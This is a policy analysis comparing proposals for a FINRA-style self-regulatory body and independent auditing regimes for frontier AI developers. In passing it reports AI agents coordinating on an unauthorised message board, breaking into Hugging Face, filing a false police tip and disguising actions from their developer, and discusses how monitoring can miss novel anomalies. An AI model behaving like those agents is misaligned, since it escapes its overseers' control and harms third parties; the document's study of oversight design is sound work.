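### From membership to appeal

FINRA's power comes first from compulsory membership. A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities and cannot choose another regulator (Mark Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). More than 3,000 firms belong, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget.

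Joining NERC, by contrast, is voluntary, but the law requires companies that own or run significant parts of the high-voltage grid to register and obey its standards whether or not they join. Members also get a say in the rules.

The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's governors to be independent of the industry, and the current board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. All of NERC's trustees except its chief executive are independent of the power companies.

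FINRA's staff usually draft its rules. At NERC, teams of industry specialists write a standard, which normally needs a two-thirds vote of power companies and other interested groups before it reaches the trustees. The vote brings in people who know the equipment, but it also lets companies delay a rule they dislike.

The government supervisor can stop any rule. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A full revision first needs public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also rewrite a rule itself. FERC can only approve a NERC standard or send it back, although it can order NERC to propose one on a given subject, as it did after Metcalf. Thomas's second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), would combine these powers, letting an AI supervisor set a deadline for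 a rule on a particular topic and write its own if the body's response was inadequate.

FINRA examines brokerage firms and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. NERC and its regional partners audit power companies and can fine them, but they can hardly expel a utility from the grid without cutting off its customers. A brokerage firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A power company can appeal to FERC and then to court.

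Under Thomas's plan for an AI body of this kind, each developer would have safety officers, who would form a committee with direct access to the body's board. If the body had existed in late May 2026, when OpenAI staff saw an agent using an improvised message board, an OpenAI safety officer could have told the committee, and other developers could have searched their own logs. The body's technical staff could then have drafted a rule requiring developers to monitor messages between agents. If the rule had counted as a minor change, it could have taken effect immediately. A full revision would probably have come too late, since the agents broke into Hugging Face about six weeks after the sighting. This scenario assumes that the safety officer would have heard about the message board.

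### Pressure without a statute

The American nuclear industry created an oversight body without a law forcing companies to join. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the utilities that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, regularly inspect and grade each plant. INPO has announced the grades in front of the assembled chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that this worked because each utility believed another serious accident at anyone's plant would threaten them all.

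Peer pressure did not always get plants to improve. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's criticism carries more weight because a government regulator can close a plant, which INPO cannot do itself.

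AI companies already have a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some work on risk. In April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. But the companies have less reason than the utilities to put pressure on each other. Most utilities sold power in separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew about safety, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers. Thomas points out that Anthropic weakened a safety commitment because it saw no sense in binding itself while competitors moved ahead. His main argument for compulsion is that a company can afford a costly precaution more easily if its rivals must take it too.

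### The proposals for an AI body

Thomas changed his design between April and July. He first wanted to recognise the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO, with a seat on the board for each member company, a budget from members' fees and a new government agency as supervisor. By July he preferred to build the supervisor out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the SRO's board by two or three, and members would elect the industry governors. A levy on companies that provide computing power would fund the SRO, so no single developer could pressure it by threatening its funding.

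Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Until FARO had technical standards to apply, outside auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also have to attest that it had followed the framework.

It is unclear how much of this Google wants to make compulsory. The company compares its FARO to bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, but says only that developers "could" hire auditors. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). One of Google's examples, the American Medical Association, is a poor model for compulsion because doctors can practise without joining it.

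Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set out a similar plan on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first voluntarily give a new standards body access to their models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter, which suits hazards that nobody has yet defined. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious enough.

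Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to make compulsory. Designers can validate a test only against dangers they know about. If the tests must also catch unknown dangers before they become compulsory, the voluntary phase may never end. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. A fixed date in the statute would settle when the tests become compulsory, and the body could still revise them afterwards.

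The reported Treasury plan is the least detailed of the four. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg article, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. It was unclear which tests the regulator would run, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. Thomas objects that the SEC, though very experienced with SROs, lacks the expertise and security-clearance arrangements to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to SROs. This overlooks FERC's authority over NERC. Congress could choose another supervisor for AI.

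| Proposal | Who must take part | Supervisor | Board | When participation becomes compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Companies above limits that might combine compute, revenue and spending | A new agency | One seat per company, plus independent directors | When Congress passes a law |
| Thomas, July | Anyone maintaining a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations; foreign companies obey the rules but have no vote | An agency built from part of CAISI | Independent majority; members elect the industry governors | When Congress passes a law, perhaps after a voluntary start |
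| Google | Developers of frontier models, with 10²⁶ operations as a first test | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Independent and industry directors, in unstated proportions | Unclear |
| Hassabis | Developers whose models reach certain scores on the body's benchmarks | The federal government; no agency named | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Once the tests prove effective |
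| Treasury plan | Not reported | SEC | Not reported | Not reported |

The plans also differ on whether they cover models used only inside a company. Hassabis's compulsory test applies when a company deploys a model on the American market, and Google's FARO would check developers before they launch one there. Neither would have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. Thomas's July plan would require tests of models that a developer only uses itself, and examiners would also look at training. A legislature worried about undefined hazards should adopt this wider coverage, since developers are likely to see new behaviour first in their own laboratories.

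### A choice of licensed verifiers

A law can also compel developers to accept private oversight without giving them all the same overseer. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark call their version of this idea *regulatory markets*. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses several private regulators. Each company must hire a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators decide how to achieve the results and compete to find better methods. If one fails, the government can take away its licence.

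This competition could help with undefined hazards, because several verifiers might look for different things while a single body may keep relying on its own tests. But the government has to be able to tell a good verifier from a bad one. Thomas argues that it could check verifiers' findings only by developing and running its own tests, which would duplicate their work. He would rather have an SRO audit developers itself, or set requirements for auditors' procedures, which are easier to check than their findings.

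Developers would also have an incentive to choose the most lenient verifier, and incident records alone might not reveal which verifiers are lenient. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have one serious incident per 100 models each year, a lax verifier's clients have two, and each verifier oversees ten models. In any year, there is about an 82% chance that the lax verifier's clients have no serious incident, and about a 74% chance that neither verifier's clients have one. The government could wait years before the two verifiers' records differed enough to justify withdrawing a licence.

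Near misses would give the regulator more data, provided that lax verifiers did not overlook them too. The regulator could instead assign verifiers to developers by lot and change them every few years, so that verifiers could not attract customers by being lenient. Developers could no longer choose their verifier, but verifiers could still try different methods.

California has adopted part of this model. Under SB 813, as Thomas described it in April 2026, a public commission would license independent verification organizations, which could give some liability benefits to the developers they verified. Participation was voluntary, so Thomas thought the bill could not stop developers from cutting safety to keep up with competitors. Newsom signed the bill in September, but he also asked for expert advice on compulsory evaluators, which suggests that the law does not require developers to accept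 one.

The original FRONTIER Act went further by requiring developers in its top tier to use a licensed verifier, though they could choose which one. Because these developers would often choose and pay their verifiers, the risk of leniency would be greatest in the tier where strict verification mattered most.

Thomas also discusses a "private governance" proposal meant to discourage leniency. Companies that join a certified private body receive protection from liability, but all of them can lose it if one member's failure causes the government to decertify the body. Members would then have reason to avoid careless partners. The threat is weaker in a body with only two or three members, so Thomas would require a minimum number. Since there are only about five frontier laboratories, that would leave room for one or two bodies at most.

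### Where the plans stood in December 2026

Hassabis wanted his standards body to be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). No such body existed by early December. The administration had circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization in the summer, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026).

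Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk spoke to Trump about one plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it, according to people quoted in *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times. Such a body might have regulated or affected their companies. In July, Musk had called Hassabis's proposal thoughtful.

The administration instead has a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed in September. On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses these deadlines would not be breaking the law.

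*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the newest bills in Congress: Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The first two would rely on independent verification organizations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

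All three bills will probably have to wait for the new Congress, in which Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's AI bill, written in the summer, before the new members arrived on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. A Democratic Congress will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

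### Industry control, rivals and antitrust

FINRA's record gives critics of self-regulation some support. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, because it advises firms involved in securities litigation, but Bennett knew the system from inside. His criticism is relevant to an AI body because it concerns large firms, and nearly all of that body's members would be large.

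Independent governors are the usual protection against industry control, but a small majority may not be enough. On a board with 12 public and 10 industry governors, a united industry group needs only two public votes to win. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time. Thomas's plan would also require a new independent governor to win majority support from both the independent and the industry governors, so five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate. He wants governors whom the industry respects, but industry governors could also use this rule to exclude candidates the industry fears.

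Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies fund shared testing equipment but not the work of defining "safe". Thomas's levy on computing power would create less separation between the body and the companies it regulates. The largest cloud providers include Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, so some of the money would still come from regulated companies or their close partners.

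Thomas replies that lobbyists already influence AI policy out of public view, and an SRO would at least give outsiders a formal role. He also argues that members would want the body to scrutinise their rivals. They would have that incentive, but a dozen companies that meet every month might prefer to go easy on one another. His stronger argument is that an AI supervisor would have only a handful of companies to watch, while the SEC has to watch thousands of brokers, among whom Bernie Madoff could hide.

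Industry can also influence which dangers the body considers. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. This matters especially for undefined hazards, because a company's engineers may see no problem in behaviour that worries outsiders. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest organizations and allied governments. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Graham Steele (2026) concludes from financial regulation that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

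Incumbents might also use the rules against newcomers. Thomas doubts that compliance costs would keep many out, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. But a rule can exclude rivals even if compliance costs little. If the body required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release, OpenAI could comply by closing access on its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. There may be good safety reasons for such a rule, so a supervisor would find it hard to tell whether competitors had written it for safety or for profit. Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board, and public comment would let excluded companies object before a rule took effect. Thomas would also leave the membership threshold and the rules for open-weight models to the supervisor.

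An agreement among competitors to delay products or limit what they sell can violate antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety. Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would clearly run that risk without legal protection. FINRA can coordinate rival brokers because Congress authorized the arrangement, and Thomas wants a statutory exception for AI safety. He suggests the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability until Congress passes one.

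The antitrust exception would need limits. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. Nasdaq's SRO had not stopped them, and the SEC later required a more diverse board with seats reserved for the public. An AI law could restrict the exception to safety measures that the supervisor had approved, and keep agreements on prices or customers subject to antitrust law.

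### Private bodies and public power

The United States Constitution limits how much governmental power Congress can give to a private organization. Under the *private nondelegation doctrine*, a private body may help regulate others only if public officials keep the final authority. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argues that an AI FINRA may exercise public power unlawfully if the government supervises it loosely, but that the approvals and appeals involved in close supervision may take away the speed that justified using a private body.

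Stock exchanges have already moved from loose to close supervision. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted government to keep its shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. After years of gaps in self-regulation, Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 and subjected more private rules and disciplinary decisions to federal review. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that Congress had given a private horse racing authority too much power, partly because its government supervisor could not rewrite its rules. Congress then gave the supervisor that power. The ruling and Congress's response support Thomas's choice to let the supervisor edit the SRO's rules, although he would allow edits only on listed subjects and with stated reasons.

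The Cato Institute proposes splitting oversight among several specialized private bodies. A body for cybersecurity would answer to CISA, for example, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. Private experts would develop tests and carry out audits, while a federal agency would make or promptly review any decision to punish a company or block a model. CAISI would set the minimum standard and define which models the system covered. The institute admits that developers might look for the most lenient body.

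This division works best for hazards that clearly fall within one body's field. An agent that files false police reports, or a group of agents that disguises its actions from its developer, does not fit neatly under cybersecurity or biology. The specialized bodies could all leave such behaviour unaddressed until it harmed someone in one of their fields. Congress could make CAISI responsible for any hazard that no other body covers, but CAISI would then need much of the expertise and staff of a general AI regulator.

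The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets, has a more basic objection. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Zac Morgan (2026) relies mainly on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. He argues that people who enforce federal law are officers of the United States and must be appointed as the clause requires, for example by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. FINRA's examiners and rule-writers were not appointed under the clause, so in his view FINRA is itself unconstitutional. The foundation has made this argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

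Government approval of each rule would not satisfy Morgan, because he objects to who holds the power, however closely the SEC supervises them. His argument also conflicts with Thomas's plan for a board whose members only the board can remove. Thomas wants this protection because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but Morgan sees that independence from the president as the defect. Congress could avoid the dispute by having properly appointed officials make all the binding decisions, but the body would then offer less protection against political interference.

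Licensed verifiers face less risk on both grounds if they only examine a developer and report what they find. A government official can then decide whether to block a model, and a court can review that decision. The constitutional problem returns if a law lets a private verifier stop a release by refusing to approve it.

### Expulsion when no rule names the conduct

If an oversight body writes rules only after learning of a hazard, a member will sometimes have already done something dangerous that no rule prohibited. FINRA has a general rule for such cases, which requires its members to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade". When the misconduct breaks no other rule, the SEC looks for bad faith or unethical behaviour. Brokers can consult decades of decisions to learn what this means, but AI developers have no comparable history. A company that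 lost its business over a phrase such as "responsible development" could therefore fairly say that it had no warning.

Expelling a company for obstructing the body is easier to justify. FINRA can bar a broker who refuses to provide information, whatever the information would have shown. An AI body could likewise punish a developer that hid its logs, shut out examiners or ignored an order to stop a test. These rules do not require anyone to predict what an AI system will do. If a model did something new and alarming, the supervisor could give the developer a clear order to contain it, and penalise the developer for disobeying. The developer would not be punished for failing to foresee the behaviour unless it had been careless in ways that existing rules already covered.

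Even then, the body probably should not be able to expel a member on its own. At a preliminary stage of *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA likely could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The Cato Institute thinks an AI body could hold similar power over a developer, with billions of dollars at stake. Thomas would leave the body with lighter penalties, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, and reserve large fines and the suspension of released models for the supervisor. In an emergency, the supervisor could suspend a model at once and hear the developer's appeal soon after.

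Expulsion would also be less effective at containing an AI hazard than it is at protecting investors. An expelled broker can no longer trade, but an expelled developer could keep using its models and computers internally. If the body's right to inspect depended on membership, it could no longer inspect the company it trusted least. The statute should therefore impose the duties on anyone who holds a frontier model, as the grid's rules bind power companies that never joined NERC.

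## What can an outside auditor check when there is no agreed standard?

Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act give outside auditors much of the work of checking whether AI developers follow an oversight body's rules. An auditor compares what a company has done with a set of criteria and gives an opinion on how well the two match. In a financial audit the criteria are accounting standards, which settle questions such as when a company may count a sale as revenue. A favourable opinion means that the accounts follow those standards, not that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying.

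No comparable standards exist for judging whether an AI model is safe, and nobody can write them for a hazard that is still undefined. Auditors can still check a good deal, but readers of their opinions need to know exactly what they checked.

### Four things to audit

| What the auditor examines | Criteria | What a favourable opinion means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the statute | The text of the law | The developer published and filed what the law requires | Whether the documents describe good practice |
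| Adherence to the developer's safety framework | The framework | The developer kept its promises | Whether it promised enough |
| Internal controls | The company's procedures, and the auditor's view of what they should achieve | The company would probably notice and correct a breach of its own rules | Whether the rules cover the hazard |
| A claim that a model is safe | A definition of "safe" and a way to measure it | The claim is true within stated limits | Everything outside those limits |

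An auditor needs a definition of the hazard only to check a claim that a model is safe. If a statute requires a developer to publish its plan for protecting unreleased model weights, the auditor can confirm that the plan was published without knowing who might try to steal the weights. If a developer's framework promises a test before each model is used internally, the auditor can ask for the dated results.

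Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of large American listed companies give an opinion on the controls over financial reporting. They assess whether each control would work if staff followed it, then check a sample to see whether staff did. If an AI developer requires every alert about an agent to reach an engineer within an hour, an auditor could pick 40 alerts from the past year and trace what happened to each. This sampling works equally well whether an alert concerned hacking or a false tip to the police, so it suits undefined hazards better than the other audits do. Judging the design of the controls is harder, because the auditor has to imagine which alerts the system ought to produce.

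There is no agreed criterion for whether a model is safe, but an auditor can often test narrower claims. If a developer says its model refused 99% of the requests in a test, for example, the auditor can repeat the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that such work by government institutes in Britain and the United States identified safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers dealt with these problems before release.

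### How a weak framework passes

The main weakness of auditing a company against its own promises is that a company can pass by promising little. In an invented example, a developer called Elm promises in its framework to review its agents' logs twice a year, and does so. Another developer, Fir, promises weekly reviews but misses five of the 52. An auditor would find that Elm had kept its promise and Fir had not, although Fir reviewed its logs 47 times and Elm only twice.

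A customer who read only the two opinions might trust the wrong company. Fir would also have a reason to promise less next year, especially since a developer in Illinois can be fined for breaking its own framework. The National Law Review warns that companies are at risk wherever their practices differ from their published commitments. An auditor could reduce the problem by publishing what each company did as well as whether it kept its promise. To remove the problem, a government has to set minimum requirements for frameworks or ask somebody to judge whether a framework is good enough.

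### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

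From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with one section of the Act. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date, or shortly before it, has 90 days to do so. The section requires developers to have a safety framework and follow it, publish reports on new models, and regularly summarize the risks from internal use. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

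The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section must consider whether the developer's public claims about safety are true. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith makes this easier, because the auditor can find that a claim was wrong but reasonable when the developer made it.

Incident reporting falls under a different section of the Act, so the audit does not expressly cover it. The auditor will see the developer's procedure for identifying incidents, since the framework must describe one, but need not check whether the developer reported every qualifying incident. This is odd, because the Act lets developers follow a federal law in place of the state's only if the federal law requires audits of incident reporting. Illinois could fix the omission by extending its own audit to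 the reporting section.

Illinois requires auditors of AI companies to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", an idea borrowed from finance. Financial auditing standards cover matters such as how to plan an audit and how much evidence to collect, while separate accounting standards define correct accounts. The AI industry has no equivalent of those accounting standards.

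The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. Failing to have an audit at all can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act repeats much of the Illinois wording, but its annual audit is narrower. The auditor judges only whether a developer has followed its own framework, and assesses the controls that support it, so Elm would pass. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) says that frameworks must conform to them. But the bill does not require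 the annual auditor to check that they do, so Elm could pass even if its framework fell below the minimum.

For the largest developers, a licensed verification organization would judge whether the framework is adequate. The bill's criterion is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $20 billion and a catastrophe at $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. Two verifiers who estimated 1% and 3% would reach opposite decisions, and neither would have much basis for the estimate if the hazard were undefined. The criterion also permits more danger as a model becomes more useful, so if the benefits doubled, the acceptable probability would rise to 4%.

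Another provision deals better with undefined hazards. If new information or an emerging capability invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must say so in a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Illinois Act imposes no such duty, so an auditor's opinion could stay on a developer's website for most of a year after it became outdated.

### Europe, California and the White House

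Under the Safety & Security Chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, qualified independent evaluators test signatories' models for systemic risks. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already judged acceptably safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators learn more about a model's behaviour this way than they would from a compliance audit, but only about the behaviour they chose to test.

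California has begun by regulating the auditors, with a state registry created by AB 1405, one of the two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. People and organizations that offer or conduct AI audits must register, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, an automated summary of a March 2026 draft, also lists bans on conflicts of interest and unauthorized disclosure, and a system for reporting misconduct.

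The governor's office called the two laws the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to reporter Richard Ramos. AB 1405 sets standards for how auditors behave, so a registered auditor could be honest, independent and discreet and still have no criterion for judging whether a model is safe. The 2025 version of the bill defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. SB 53 does not require audits, so rules limited to covered audits would not affect a frontier developer's voluntary audit under that law.

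Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development" (September 2026). Under deadlines the companies later accepted, they are due to choose their auditors a month before they settle what the auditors will measure. An auditor hired in December could help write sensible standards, but it would then judge its client's controls against rules it had helped the client draft.

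### How sure the auditor is

Two auditors can give the same opinion after very different amounts of work. Financial auditors therefore distinguish *limited assurance*, which roughly means they noticed nothing wrong, from *reasonable assurance*, which means they looked hard enough to say the accounts are right. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors, proposes a similar scale for AI. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how long the auditor works and how much the auditor takes on trust.

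| Level | Time | Main work | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test one system from outside, with its safety filters on and off; read some internal documents and interview key staff | Possible; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Examine several systems and the company's practices; repeat some of its own tests; compare written policy with how staff make decisions | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
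| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine all models in full, with authority to look into any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Detect active attempts by the company to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. Many of the contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and would gain business if governments required more audits. The scale is still useful to a sceptic, because auditors who use it have to disclose how little some audits establish.

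A higher assurance level makes the auditor's conclusion more certain but does not improve the criteria. An AAL-4 audit of Elm would show almost beyond doubt that Elm reads its logs twice a year, but not whether that is often enough. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act sets a level for the annual audit, so a developer could meet the requirement with a fairly light examination. A legislature could at least require each report to state its level of assurance on the first page.

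### Testing the monitoring instead of the hazard

An auditor can test how well a developer notices unusual events, even without being able to say what a dangerous one will look like. Companies can plant imitation failures in their own logs, and an auditor can do the same without warning the staff who monitor those logs.

Suppose an auditor plants 60 harmless anomalies over three months. In some, an agent appears to contact an outside server, and in others it disguises a command or copies a password. The developer's monitoring catches all 60. If it missed 5% of such anomalies on average, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. A statistical shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure,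 which here is 3/60, or 5%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 anomalies and no misses.

The calculation assumes that the 60 anomalies are independent tests. If the auditor wrote six scripts and planted ten copies of each, a filter that recognised one copy would probably recognise the other nine. The auditor would then have closer to six tests than 60, and the limit on the miss rate would be about 39%. The auditor also has to count false alarms, because software that flagged every transcript would catch all 60 anomalies but would be useless.

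Even a well-designed test provides little evidence about kinds of anomaly that nobody thought to plant. The 5% limit applies to events like those in the sample, which the auditor had to imagine. Few auditors would have thought to plant anything like the false tip to the Philadelphia police before it became public. Suppose that 80% of the real anomalies at this developer resemble the planted ones and 20% are of new kinds. The monitoring could then miss up to 5% of the familiar anomalies and all of the new ones, or 24% of the total, and still be consistent with the test result. Nobody knows the actual share of new kinds.

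Auditors can learn a little about how a developer's monitoring handles new kinds of incident by using incidents from other companies. When an incident at one company becomes public, auditors could plant imitations of it at other companies whose monitoring was designed earlier. Suppose a developer's monitoring caught ten out of ten such incidents, each of a different kind. The upper limit on its miss rate would be about 26%, provided the next new kind of incident resembled those ten as much as they resembled one another. This is weak evidence, but it bears on whether the monitoring catches kinds of incident it wasn't designed for. Auditors would have to change the incidents every year, because developers would otherwise tune their filters to the test.

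Tracking what happens after the first alert about each planted anomaly is probably more useful than calculating the percentage that staff notice. In May 2026 an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board they should not have had, but in July the managers who needed to know about it did not. An audit that recorded only whether anyone noticed would have counted the sighting in OpenAI's favor. The auditor should also record how long the alert took to reach someone with the power to stop the system, and what that person did.

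### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor who does its annual audit. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. It is also unclear whether "financial interest" covers an auditor that sells the developer other services, such as advice on safety testing.

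Financial auditing shows why those services matter. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor and a new partner to take charge of the audit every five years. Illinois could adopt all three rules without knowing anything more about AI hazards.

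Under those reforms, companies still paid their own auditors. The best evidence for changing that comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories later polluted less.

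The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Gujarat also had a numerical limit, and a second person could measure the same chimney. An AI auditor who wrongly called a developer's controls adequate would be much harder to catch. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would still remove their reason to please the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

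A waiting period might have prevented a later scandal. The accounting firm KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors, and some of them gave KPMG secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and other misconduct.

### Too few people who can do the work

Long waiting periods are a problem when few people understand the subject. SB 315 requires an auditor to have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and many of those people have worked for the developers or soon will. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study by Ziosi and others, says California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, the agency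 that receives California's incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage of verifiers. The largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the government had licensed a verifier that could take on a client, and verifiers could subcontract parts of the work to specialists. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry. But the bill's ordinary annual audits would start a year after enactment even if there were too few competent auditors.

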